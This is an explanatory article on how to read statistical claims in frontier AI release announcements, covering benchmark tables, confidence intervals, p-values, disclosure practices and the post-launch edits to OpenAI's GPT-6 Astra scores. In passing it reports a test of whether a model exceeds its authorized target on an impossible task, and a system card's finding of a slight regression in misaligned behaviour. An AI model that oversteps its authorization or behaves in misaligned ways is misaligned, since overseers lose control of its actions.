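# Statistical Significance Claims in Frontier AI Model Release Announcements

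## Release announcements, benchmark scores and the statistics needed to read them

When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google launches a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at the time), it publishes a release announcement. The announcement describes the model, lists prices and usually includes a table of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Each row of the table is a benchmark and each column is a model, with the new model first. A longer document, the system card, covers the capability and safety tests in more detail.

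The sentence above the table uses the scores to claim that the new model is "state of the art" (it has the best known result), improves on the last one, or is safer. Judging such a claim requires statistics because a score is measured on a limited number of tasks, and a second measurement would have come out a little different. Labs seldom account for this. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, describes the dominant practice as printing one accuracy figure per model and declaring the higher-scoring model better, without testing whether chance could have produced the gap.

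### How a release table comes about

OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, has a typical but long table, with 40 rows and columns for six models. OpenAI tested its own models at several effort settings, which control how much reasoning a model may do before it answers, and reported the highest score from any setting.

Scores in the same row of a comparison table can come from different testers using different software and tools. For one computer-use test, OpenAI took the Claude scores from the benchmark's official leaderboard, and for a medical test it ran the Claude models itself. In two other rows, the scores listed under Claude Fable belong to Claude Mythos, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the methods note for its Gemini 3.5 Flash model, describes its sources more systematically. Unless it states otherwise, Google uses the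 figures other companies report for their own models, and the exceptions come from public leaderboards or Google's own runs. On one coding benchmark, Google averaged its own model's score over five runs and used an in-house harness, the software and tools through which a model takes a test.

OpenAI's table lists GPT-6 Astra at 64.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a test of scientific work done by AI agents. The comparison table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, from November, lists the same model at 68.1% on the same version of the benchmark. A fresh run, another harness or another effort setting could each account for the 3.5-point difference. Anthropic's own model scored 74.6%, so it leads by either figure, but many leads in these tables are smaller than 3.5 points. According to a note on another row of Anthropic's table, for a cybersecurity benchmark, each lab's scores come from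 different tasks, so readers can't compare the scores in that row.

Announcements may also compare a new model with outdated scores for its rivals. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, published in July 2024, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan examined Anthropic's launch of Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic compared Opus with OpenAI's GPT-4 using GPT-4 scores from March 2023, and Opus appeared to win on every benchmark. OpenAI had since released newer versions, including GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. Chan didn't think Anthropic had acted unreasonably, since it used the scores OpenAI had published at GPT-4's release. He also found Opus slightly better in his own use.

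The research group Epoch AI compared developers' own scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with scores from its own runs of models from 2023 to 2025. Most of the scores agreed closely, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. However, GPQA is a multiple-choice test, so a tester's choices have less room to affect the score than on a task where an agent works for an hour with tools. Some outside testers avoid mixing scores from different test settings by running every model themselves under common settings, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes.

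The lab also chooses which benchmarks to report. Dartmouth's *AI Model Benchmark Comparison*, a guide for the college's users, cites this freedom as one reason a true comparison between providers is difficult. In OpenAI's table, 13 of the 40 rows have no score for any other company's model, so those rows can't support a claim that OpenAI's model leads. Scores can be missing for a good reason. OpenAI notes that the Claude Fable models refuse most of the questions on three biology and chemistry benchmarks.

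### Five kinds of claim

A launch post makes at least five kinds of claim, although phrases like "state of the art" and "a new bar" sound like the same kind. Evidence that would settle one kind may be useless for another. The GPT-6 Astra post has an example of each.

| Claim | Example from OpenAI's post | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A level | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems | The number of problems, and a range of uncertainty around the score |
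| A lead | "The best model for software engineering to date" | Both models on the same tasks under the same conditions, and a range around the gap |
| An improvement | 72.6% on a computer-use test, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol | The same comparison with the older model, with harness and effort held fixed |
| A threshold crossed | The model meets the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's risk framework | A line drawn before the test, and results clearly on one side of it |
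| An absence of bad behaviour | On an impossible task, the model went beyond its authorized target in 0% of cases | The number of trials, which limits how high the true rate could still be |

Headlines and results tables differ most easily on which model leads. OpenAI's post has six rows under coding. A Claude model beats GPT-6 Astra on three of them, by between 0.2 and 1.1 points, and Astra leads Google's model by 0.3 on one of the others. Which model is best at coding therefore depends on which rows are counted. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee combined many benchmarks into a single scale, on which Astra came first overall with 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

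Whether a new model is an improvement depends just as much on the choice of test. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) scored GPT-6 Astra level with GPT-5.6 Sol on its general Intelligence Index and 2 points higher on its index of coding agents. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, under the heading "A new standard for professional work". Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) records a gain of 5 points for that model on the general index and none on coding. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol gained 2 points on the general index and lost 3 on coding.

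A single benchmark can give stronger evidence that a model improved on its predecessor than that it beats a competitor. OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, and 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI also noted that Claude's leaderboard score excludes nine tasks that involved a fallback model. The comparison with Claude may therefore use averages over different sets of tasks, and readers can't tell from the announcement whether including the nine would widen or narrow the gap.

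Safety claims take the same forms, and whether a model looks better or worse can depend on which model it is compared with. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls the model "a slight regression" on overall misaligned behaviour compared with Claude Opus 5, but an improvement over two other earlier models.

### What a score of 80 out of 100 means

In a hypothetical example, a benchmark has 100 items, each a single question or task. A model gets one trial, or attempt, at each item and answers 80 correctly, so its score is 80%.

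If the benchmark's makers had drawn another 100 items from the same pool of tasks, the model might have got 77 right, or 84. The standard error is how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance, which here is 4 percentage points. Going about two standard errors in each direction from the score of 80% gives the 95% confidence interval, from about 72% to 88%. The "95%" describes the method rather than any one interval. If many testers each drew their own 100 items and built an interval this way, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate.

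Suppose the model's true success rate is only 70%. A score at least 10 points away from 70, in either direction, would still turn up by luck in about 4% of such tests. This 0.04 is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as far out as the observed one if the assumption being tested were true. If the assumed rate is 75% instead, the p-value is about 0.3. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so a score of 80 differs significantly from 70 but not from 75. The interval leads to the same conclusions, since 70 lies outside it and 75 inside. The p-value is calculated by supposing that the assumption is true, so it is not, as people often think, the probability that the assumption is true.

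A significance test for a lead or an improvement usually tests the assumption that the two models are equally good. Chandrahas gives an example of how such a claim could read: A beats B by 3.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.0, a p-value of 0.002 and 1,319 items. In the same paper, Chandrahas reanalyses a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with thousands of questions. After correcting for the 36 possible pairings of the models, Chandrahas found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant, so part of the ranking could be due to luck even on a test of that size.

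The standard error of 4 points treats the 100 items as a sample from a larger pool, so the target of inference, the quantity the score estimates, is the model's success rate on the whole pool. Other targets are possible. If the target is how the model did on these items in this run, 80% is the exact answer. If it is how the model would do on the same items in another run, the error depends on how consistent the model is. A model that always solves the same 80 items and always fails the other 20 will score 80% every time, whereas the score of a model with an 80% chance on every item will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 4 points.

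A buyer usually cares about the larger pool, but inferences about it are the hardest to defend because benchmark items are rarely drawn at random from any pool. Chan points out that standard tests tend to use multiple-choice questions because they are easy to mark, although people mostly use the models to write free text. The usual confidence interval does not account for that mismatch.

### What significance leaves out

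A statistically significant difference can be small. If the invented benchmark had 10,000 items, the standard error would shrink to 0.4 points, and a rise from 80% to 82% between two models would be clearly significant, though users might not notice it at work. Chan argued in 2024 that differences of less than 1% mean little in practice because scores track real-world performance too loosely.

Statistical significance also does not establish that a benchmark measures what its name suggests. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that, after the launch of GPT-6.2, early testers complained of unproductive loops, confusing answers and tasks that the model declared finished too soon, despite its impressive benchmark results. OpenAI replied that some of the reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but accepted that the user experience could be improved. Complaints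 from early testers are weak evidence about a model, but they concern problems that a pass rate may not capture. Chan cites stronger evidence from OpenAI's own InstructGPT research, in which extra training worsened a model's benchmark scores but people preferred its answers.

A p-value also can't show whether the comparison was fair. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, against 86.8% for Claude 3 Opus. Chan noticed that GPT-4o had written out its reasoning before each answer and the other models had not. When tested the same way as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which reduced its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4.

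### Random error and bias

The 4 points in the invented example are random error. This kind of error comes from chance in which items the makers picked and in the run itself, because most models choose their words partly at random. A number called the seed fixes those choices. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of research on the subject, adds variation from the hardware, the environment in which an agent works and the evaluation procedure. Random error raises a score on some occasions and lowers it on others, so it averages out. Using four times as many items halves the standard error.

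Bias shifts a score in the same direction every time. The best-known source is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or their answers. A lab can also introduce bias through the settings it chooses, as with GPT-4o, and a grading program can introduce it by accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones.

More data doesn't correct faulty marking, and can mislead the reader further. If faulty marking adds 5 points to the invented model's score of 80%, its true rate is 75%. With 100 items, the confidence interval of 72% to 88% still includes the true rate. With 10,000 items, the interval narrows to about 79% to 81%, which excludes the true rate and would make a reader very confident of a wrong number.

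A footnote in the GPT-6 Astra post shows how much a test setting can affect a score. OpenAI built a test from 20 recent vulnerabilities in the code that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measured how often a model could exploit them. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%. OpenAI adds that the 5.5% is an artefact of a cap of 300 turns per attempt, and that the older model reached 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. Another thousand attempts under the same cap would have made the 5.5% more precise without removing the effect of the cap. Astra is far ahead on either figure, but the size of the improvement depends on the cap, and a confidence interval doesn't account for that.

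To remedy bias, testers have to change how they design and run a test. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial in which outside organisations test one of its Gemini models on confidential benchmarks inside a cryptographic enclosure, so that the company can't use the questions to prepare later models. This deals with one source of contamination, but bias from the choice of settings or from faulty marking needs other checks.

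## What labs disclose about uncertainty, and what the rules ask of them

A reader checking a claim in a release announcement needs to know how many items the benchmark has, how many times the model attempted each one, what any error bars represent, and who tested the rival models. None of the main rules on AI evaluation requires a lab to publish these facts alongside its benchmark table. Labs publish some of them anyway, usually in the system card rather than the announcement.

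### What existing rules require

The most specific rule applies to academic papers. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires a checklist with every submission. One question is whether the paper reports error bars "suitably and correctly defined" or gives other appropriate information about statistical significance. Under the guidelines, authors should explain how they calculated the error bars and which source of variation they capture, such as different random seeds. Authors may use bars of one standard error if they label them. The checklist applies only to papers submitted to the conference, and authors may answer "no" and give a reason.

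The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta declined. For the most capable models, signatories commit to evaluations with "internal validity", "external validity" and "reproducibility". This means a result should be correct for the test as it was run, carry over to situations outside the test, and come out the same when someone repeats it. The commitment covers only evaluations of systemic risks, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks, so a signatory can still publish a coding score with no confidence interval. Signatories send their full results to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

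In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty, share the details of their tests and qualify their claims. This guidance comes closest to what readers of benchmark results in a release announcement need, but it is not binding.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law also bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It sets no statistical standard for the assessments, and it doesn't cover claims about which model is best at coding.

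*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 21 governance frameworks, including regulations and AI companies' own safety policies. Most lacked guidance on rigorous reporting. The review came out before the final EU code and the California law, but neither provides that guidance for capability scores.

The same researchers scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside testers. They gave each report 0, 1 or 2 points on nine features, such as its methods, its limitations and the testers' access to the model. They judged only whether a report contained the information, not the quality of the tests. The average score was 0.86. Reports did best on acknowledging limitations (1.30) and worst on how the testers were chosen and paid (0.15).

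Scores seem to depend on the type of document as well as the lab. Meta's paper on Llama 3 scored 1.11, and its shorter model card scored 0.78. Google's four documents ranged from 0.56 for the Gemma 2 card to 1.44 for the Gemini 1.5 paper. A lab may therefore leave information it has out of the document that most people read.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra post has 17 footnotes, mostly about the models, settings or scores in its tables. Some disclose choices that could favour OpenAI. On one coding benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to write clean code that a project could merge. On a hacking benchmark, it lifted a six-hour time limit for its own models and says this made little difference. But the tables have no error bars, and the footnotes give the number of items for only one test, a set of 20 browser vulnerabilities.

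Readers can sometimes infer details that a lab has left out. If a model had one attempt at each of the 20 vulnerabilities, and each attempt either succeeded or failed, every score would be a multiple of 5%. OpenAI reports 39.0%, 5.5% and 11.5%, so it probably averaged over repeated attempts. Ten attempts per vulnerability is the smallest number that fits all three scores. That would make 200 attempts, but they would provide much less information than 200 separate items because they would cover only 20 vulnerabilities.

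OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in SRE-Bench in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. The benchmark tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. Together, the two figures show that Astra failed many tasks on one attempt that it could solve on another.

OpenAI also acknowledges a concern that its models' exposure to old software vulnerabilities may have affected its hacking results. In response, it added SRE-Bench and the set of 20 recent vulnerabilities, which is more than most launch posts include on contamination.

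The sources of rivals' scores are harder to follow. OpenAI notes that Claude's scores on BenchCAD, a design benchmark, reflect three changes to the test that Anthropic describes in its system card, but doesn't say whether its own models were tested with the same changes. The post gives no source for Claude's scores on FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark on which Astra scored 97.6%.

Anthropic discloses less on its Claude Fable 5.2 page, which gives no item counts, numbers of trials, error bars or contamination statement and refers readers to the system card for methods. Anthropic does state that scores come from each model's highest available effort setting unless marked otherwise. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 is marked as run at "Xhigh" and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at "Medium".

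Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, found in the system card that Fable scored lower on this benchmark at Max, the top effort setting, than at Xhigh, even though Max cost $44.70 per task. People who read only the table would not know this. Franzen also counted a new Claude model in first place on 13 of 15 score lines, but several of those lines have no score for Carbon.

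Some launch claims don't need an error bar, because one success is enough to show that a model can do something. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with achievements of this kind, including three working electronic devices that the models designed from scratch and a formalized proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours. To judge how often the models succeed at such tasks, readers would also need the number of attempts.

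Anthropic's system cards contain much more about method. For the Claude Fable 5 card of June 2026, Digital Applied (2026) reports that Anthropic averaged scores over five trials at maximum effort unless it noted otherwise. Anthropic took rivals' figures from the rivals' own published cards. Among the tests, SWE-bench Verified has 500 software issues and Toolathlon, which tests the use of everyday software tools, has 108 tasks, according to Agentpedia.

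The card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, has a section on contamination. According to *Section 6*, an online summary of the card's capability tests, Anthropic removed SWE-bench problems that the model might have memorized, and the model still showed gains however strict the filter was. Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro, a visual reasoning test, because it could not resolve its concerns about contamination. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page from the same set of notes about the benchmark of 2,500 expert questions, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the questions and marked an answer wrong if the model had looked it up on such a site.

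Cards can also express uncertainty in words rather than intervals. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that the model falls short of the company's higher threshold for biological and chemical risk. A reader can't tell from the phrase how close the call was.

Raw counts are more useful because readers can calculate confidence intervals from them. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a result from Anthropic's latest card, in which 13 of 16 participants in a biology exercise said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. That is 81%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 93%.

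Anthropic's table for Fable 5.1 included a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points for Terminal-Bench-Science scores, according to Vellum. A 95% interval would extend about 7 to 9 points on each side of a score. OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores for the same model, GPT-6 Astra, differ by 3.5 points on this benchmark, which is about one standard error. Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 gives scores for the same benchmark without standard errors.

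The table below lists announcements and system cards separately. For Google, the source is the methods note for Gemini 3.5 Flash, an older model than Gemini 4.

| Document | Number of items | Trials per item | Error bars | Source of rivals' scores | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra post | 20 for one test, otherwise not given | Results for one and four attempts on SRE-Bench, otherwise not given | None in the tables | OpenAI's own runs and a leaderboard for some rows, otherwise not given | Concern about old vulnerabilities, with two new tests added |
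| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra system card | Missing for the hallucination test | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 page | Not given | Not given | None | Not given, except for one robotics test that Anthropic ran | None |
| Anthropic, system cards for earlier 2026 models | 500 for SWE-bench Verified, 108 for Toolathlon | Five for Fable 5, unless noted | Not checked | Rivals' own cards | A section in the Mythos Preview card |
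| Google, Gemini 3.5 Flash methods note | Not checked | Five runs on one coding benchmark | Not checked | Rivals' own figures, unless noted | Not checked |

Even a stated number of items can mislead if the model refused some of them. Claude Fable 5 declines some requests and passes them to an older model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model ranked first in outside tests on the questions it answered itself, but dropped substantially when testers counted refusals as failures. Agentpedia reports that the fallback occurred in 20.9% of trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. The resulting score partly measures the older model, so readers need the refusal rate as well as the number of items.

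Outside checking of Fable 5 was also limited. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations on the model because Anthropic required the right to retain data and the foundation did not want to expose its private questions.

Outside testers often publish the confidence intervals that labs leave out. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 an Elo score, a rating calculated from head-to-head comparisons, of 1,853 on a test of professional work. Claude Opus 5 scored 1,824, and Artificial Analysis noted that the two models' confidence intervals overlap. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports the leaderboard's 95% intervals and number of tasks (55). The interval was 1,246 to 1,297 for Fable 5.2 and 1,176 to 1,232 for the runner-up, Claude Sonnet 5.5.

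Anthropic's table gives Elo scores from another Artificial Analysis test, AA-Briefcase, without intervals. Opus 5.5 scores 1,800 and Fable 5.2 scores 1,785, which Franzen counts as a win for Opus. On an earlier round of AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis called two models 9 points apart "effectively tied". The 15-point gap could also be a tie, depending on the intervals.

### Error bars that show half the interval

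Academic researchers don't do much better, despite checklists like the one at NeurIPS. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences that introduced or used language-model benchmarks. Only about 16% (some 71 papers) used statistical methods to compare models. Because the review covers conference papers, it doesn't measure how often labs test their launch claims. It does suggest that labs inherited the habit of reporting scores without measures of uncertainty from the research field they grew out of.

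Error bars have become more common in lab publications during 2026, but many are hard to interpret. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, looked at recent charts from labs and testers. In almost all of them, the bars showed one standard error on each side of the score, a range with about a 68% chance of covering the true value. A 95% confidence interval is roughly twice as wide. Arawjo argues that people assume either kind of bar is nearly certain to contain the true value, so the shorter bars make them overconfident.

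In the earlier example of a model that scores 80% with a standard error of 4 points, the one-standard-error bar runs from 76% to 84%, about half the width of the 95% interval.

Suppose a second model, tested on a separate set of items, also has a standard error of 4 points. The one-standard-error bars stop touching once the scores are more than 8 points apart. But the gap between the scores contains chance error from both, so its standard error is about 5.7 points. An 8-point gap then has a p-value of about 0.16, well above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The gap has to reach about 11 points to be significant.

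The 95% intervals mislead in the other direction, because two of them can overlap even when the difference is significant. They overlap until the scores are nearly 16 points apart, where the p-value is about 0.006, a figure Arawjo also gives. The overlap that Artificial Analysis noted between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 therefore casts doubt on the lead but doesn't show that the models are equal. Bars on single scores are a rough guide to a comparison, whichever kind the lab draws, and an interval around the difference between the scores is better.

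Labels are often missing too. Arawjo found that Scale AI, a company that runs benchmarks, printed a plus-or-minus figure on its leaderboard and labelled it only a "range". Epoch AI labelled the bars on its interactive chart as standard errors in just two of the chart's views. Google DeepMind did identify the plus-or-minus figures for a mathematics system as standard errors. Arawjo found only one report with 95% intervals, from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, and its bars were so faint that they were hard to see.

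Anthropic labelled some recent error bars "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Arawjo objects that readers can't tell whether these are standard errors or confidence intervals, or at what level of confidence. A bootstrap estimates chance error by repeatedly drawing from existing results and recalculating the score each time. "Within problems" most naturally means that Anthropic drew only among the trials of each problem and kept the set of problems fixed. If so, the bars show how much the score would change in another run on the same problems, but not how much it would change if the benchmark's makers had chosen different ones. The bars would then be too short, even if doubled, for a buyer who wants to know about similar tasks in general.

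Arawjo would also replace error bars with shading that fades outside the 95% interval, because people tend to treat the end of a bar as a border between possible and impossible values. Experiments by Michael Correll and Michael Gleicher (2014) support this: people drew more accurate conclusions from graded charts than from bars. But a new chart style would help less than a plain label, and it can't help where a lab publishes no uncertainty.

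### How the GPT-6 Astra post changed after publication

Scores can change after a launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra post to trace how OpenAI edited it over two days.

Before the launch, OpenAI gave journalists a draft in which Astra scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a model learns unfamiliar games. OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, 2026, then withdrew it. The company's account posted a link at 3:32 p.m. that led to an error message, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the link again at 3:50. By about 5 p.m., readers could generally open the page, and five of its measures had changed.

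The table shows the changes that Forlini traced over time, along with the scores in the post on September 5.

| Score | Sept 3, 2:23 p.m. | Sept 3, after 5 p.m. | Sept 4, evening | Sept 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
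| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| Recent browser vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6% throughout, but its lead over Claude Fable 5.1 went from about 10 points to 20, then to 15, and back to 10. Most readers first saw the post when it showed the largest lead.

Other edits were small or helped a competitor. Astra gained 0.2 points on a coding test. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test for which OpenAI ran the Claude models itself, Fable 5.1 rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol's higher score on the browser vulnerabilities also made Astra's improvement over it look smaller. Overall, the edits don't look like a consistent attempt to flatter Astra, though the two most visible ones did flatter it.

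OpenAI first told Forlini that it had withdrawn the post because of a bug in its publishing system, then blamed an internet outage, and finally said that it could not disclose the reason but that the benchmark figures had nothing to do with it. A spokesperson said that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. The spokesperson added that the company had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the performance available to users.

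That statement is more informative about uncertainty than anything in the tables. If noise of a few points is normal, it is larger than several of the gaps in the coding rows, yet OpenAI kept its claim to have the best model for software engineering.

Noise is a less convincing explanation for the hallucination rates. Both models' rates fell, by 2.2 and 2.8 points, and then returned to exactly their old values. Random variation in two fresh, independent runs would be unlikely to produce that pattern. A change in the settings or grading that OpenAI later reversed would explain it better, though the company hasn't confirmed this.

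The number of test items would help settle the question. If the test had 200 items and the two results came from independent runs, a fall from 4.2% to 2% would have a p-value of about 0.2, so chance could easily explain it. With 1,000 items, the p-value would be about 0.004. But Stanford researchers Anka Reuel, a coauthor of *Audit Cards*, and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card omits the number of items and gives "barely any details" about this evaluation. They also pointed out that a lab can quickly rerun tests under different conditions, and that better numbers help its marketing.

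The FrontierMath scores fit a set of 41 problems almost exactly, which would make each problem worth 2.4 points. If so, Fable 5.1 went from 36 solved problems to 32, then 34, then back to 36, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost one problem and regained it. A second run or a new effort setting could produce a difference of four problems. OpenAI didn't explain in the post why it had replaced one figure with another.

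OpenAI has given a reason to distrust each of the two scores for the browser vulnerabilities. It told Forlini that it was considering a return to 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a level of reasoning that customers could not buy. But in the September 5 version, OpenAI treats the 5.5% as too low in the footnote about the cap on turns. Both reasons could be true, but they leave readers unsure which score better represents the product.

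OpenAI said that adjustments between a draft and the final version were normal. It attributed the ARC-AGI-3 result, by then 99.9%, partly to the choice of harness. The ARC Prize Foundation had measured that score with a more powerful harness than its standard one. Astra scored 63% with the standard harness.

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, also found the late changes unsurprising. The version of the model, its settings and the grading often still change in the last days before a launch. Chen wants companies to report what changed in a test whenever they revise a score. That would have answered most of the questions about the Astra post.

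Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 on June 9 and added a dated list of corrections two days later. One correction concerns the model's best Vending-Bench result, which came at high effort, not maximum effort as the card had first stated. Anthropic documents its launch tables less carefully. Vellum's account of the September table lists Fable 5.1 at 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, while the November page for Fable 5.2 lists Fable 5.1 at 65.6%, with no note about the difference.

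## How to put an interval on a single score

To put an interval on a published score, a reader chooses the target of inference, counts the items and the trials per item, and picks a method that fits. The target comes first because the same run can have a standard error of under 2 points for one target and about 6 points for another.

### The target

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, February 2026) distinguishes a model's benchmark accuracy, which is its success rate on the benchmark's own items, from its generalized accuracy, which is its success rate on the larger pool of similar tasks. The plain average estimates both. Generalized accuracy has the wider interval because its estimate also depends on which items the benchmark's makers happened to pick. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, compares several models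 on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The wording of a claim usually shows which target applies. "Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0" is a claim about the benchmark. A claim to be "the best model for software engineering" needs the wider interval because it extends beyond the benchmark to software engineering in general.

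### Items and trials

Many benchmarks in current release tables are small. In the Claude Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic reports results on FrontierSWE v2 (34 tasks), ArXivMath (49 problems), the physics test CritPt (71), DeepSWE (113) and FrontierCode (150). Humanity's Last Exam, with 2,500 questions, is an exception.

The sample size for the interval is the number of items the lab scored. ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding software from its compiled form, has 200 tasks, but Anthropic dropped 34 because the original program failed too many of the checks, leaving 166. ProgramBench uses more than 247,000 automatic checks to grade the rebuilt programs, but the sample size is still 166 because the checks on any one program largely pass or fail together.

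Trials per item vary too. Anthropic's default in the card is five, but it used four on ArXivMath and 16 on CritPt.

### The binomial standard error

Suppose a model has a probability p of succeeding on each trial, and a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The average result is p. A success lies 1 − p above that average and occurs with probability p, while a failure lies p below it and occurs with probability 1 − p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is therefore

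p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n. The standard error is the square root:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 80 correct answers out of 100, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points, as in the earlier example. The standard error is largest when p is 50%, so it never exceeds 5 points on a test of 100 independent items.

The binomial formula doesn't fit benchmarks that give partial credit. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends a more general version that replaces p(1 − p) with the variance of the item scores. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, found that Meta used the binomial formula throughout its Llama 3 report, even for fractional scores, where it tends to make the intervals too wide.

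### Variation between items and within them

The binomial formula requires independent results. Ten trials of one task do not count as ten independent results, because a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again.

To handle repeated trials, let x be the model's chance of success on a given item. The variance of x across items, V, is the between-item part of the variation. Results on a single item also vary from trial to trial, with variance x(1 − x). The average of this variance over all items, W, is the within-item part.

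For tests marked right or wrong, the two parts add up to p(1 − p). The average of x(1 − x) is p minus the average of x², and the average of x² is p² + V, so W = p(1 − p) − V. With n items and K trials of each, the standard error for generalized accuracy is

SE = √(V/n + W/(nK))

K divides only W, so more trials average out the model's inconsistency on each item. Shrinking the between-item part requires more items, because repeated trials give no information about items outside the benchmark.

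The table gives the standard error, in points, for three imaginary models that each score 50% on 100 items.

| Trials per item | Always solves half the items, always fails the rest | Chances spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 50% chance on every item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.9 | 0 |

The middle column uses Miller's example, where V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Going from one trial to four halves the variance, but no number of trials can remove more than two-thirds of the single-trial variance. Miller's rule is to add trials until W/K is much smaller than V.

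Tests with similar scores can differ in how much results vary between trials of the same question and between questions. NIST found that a set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two groups of tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and one that asks whether an argument is logically valid. The models answered each table problem more consistently across trials, but the table problems varied more in difficulty. Extra trials per question would therefore reduce uncertainty more on the logic questions.

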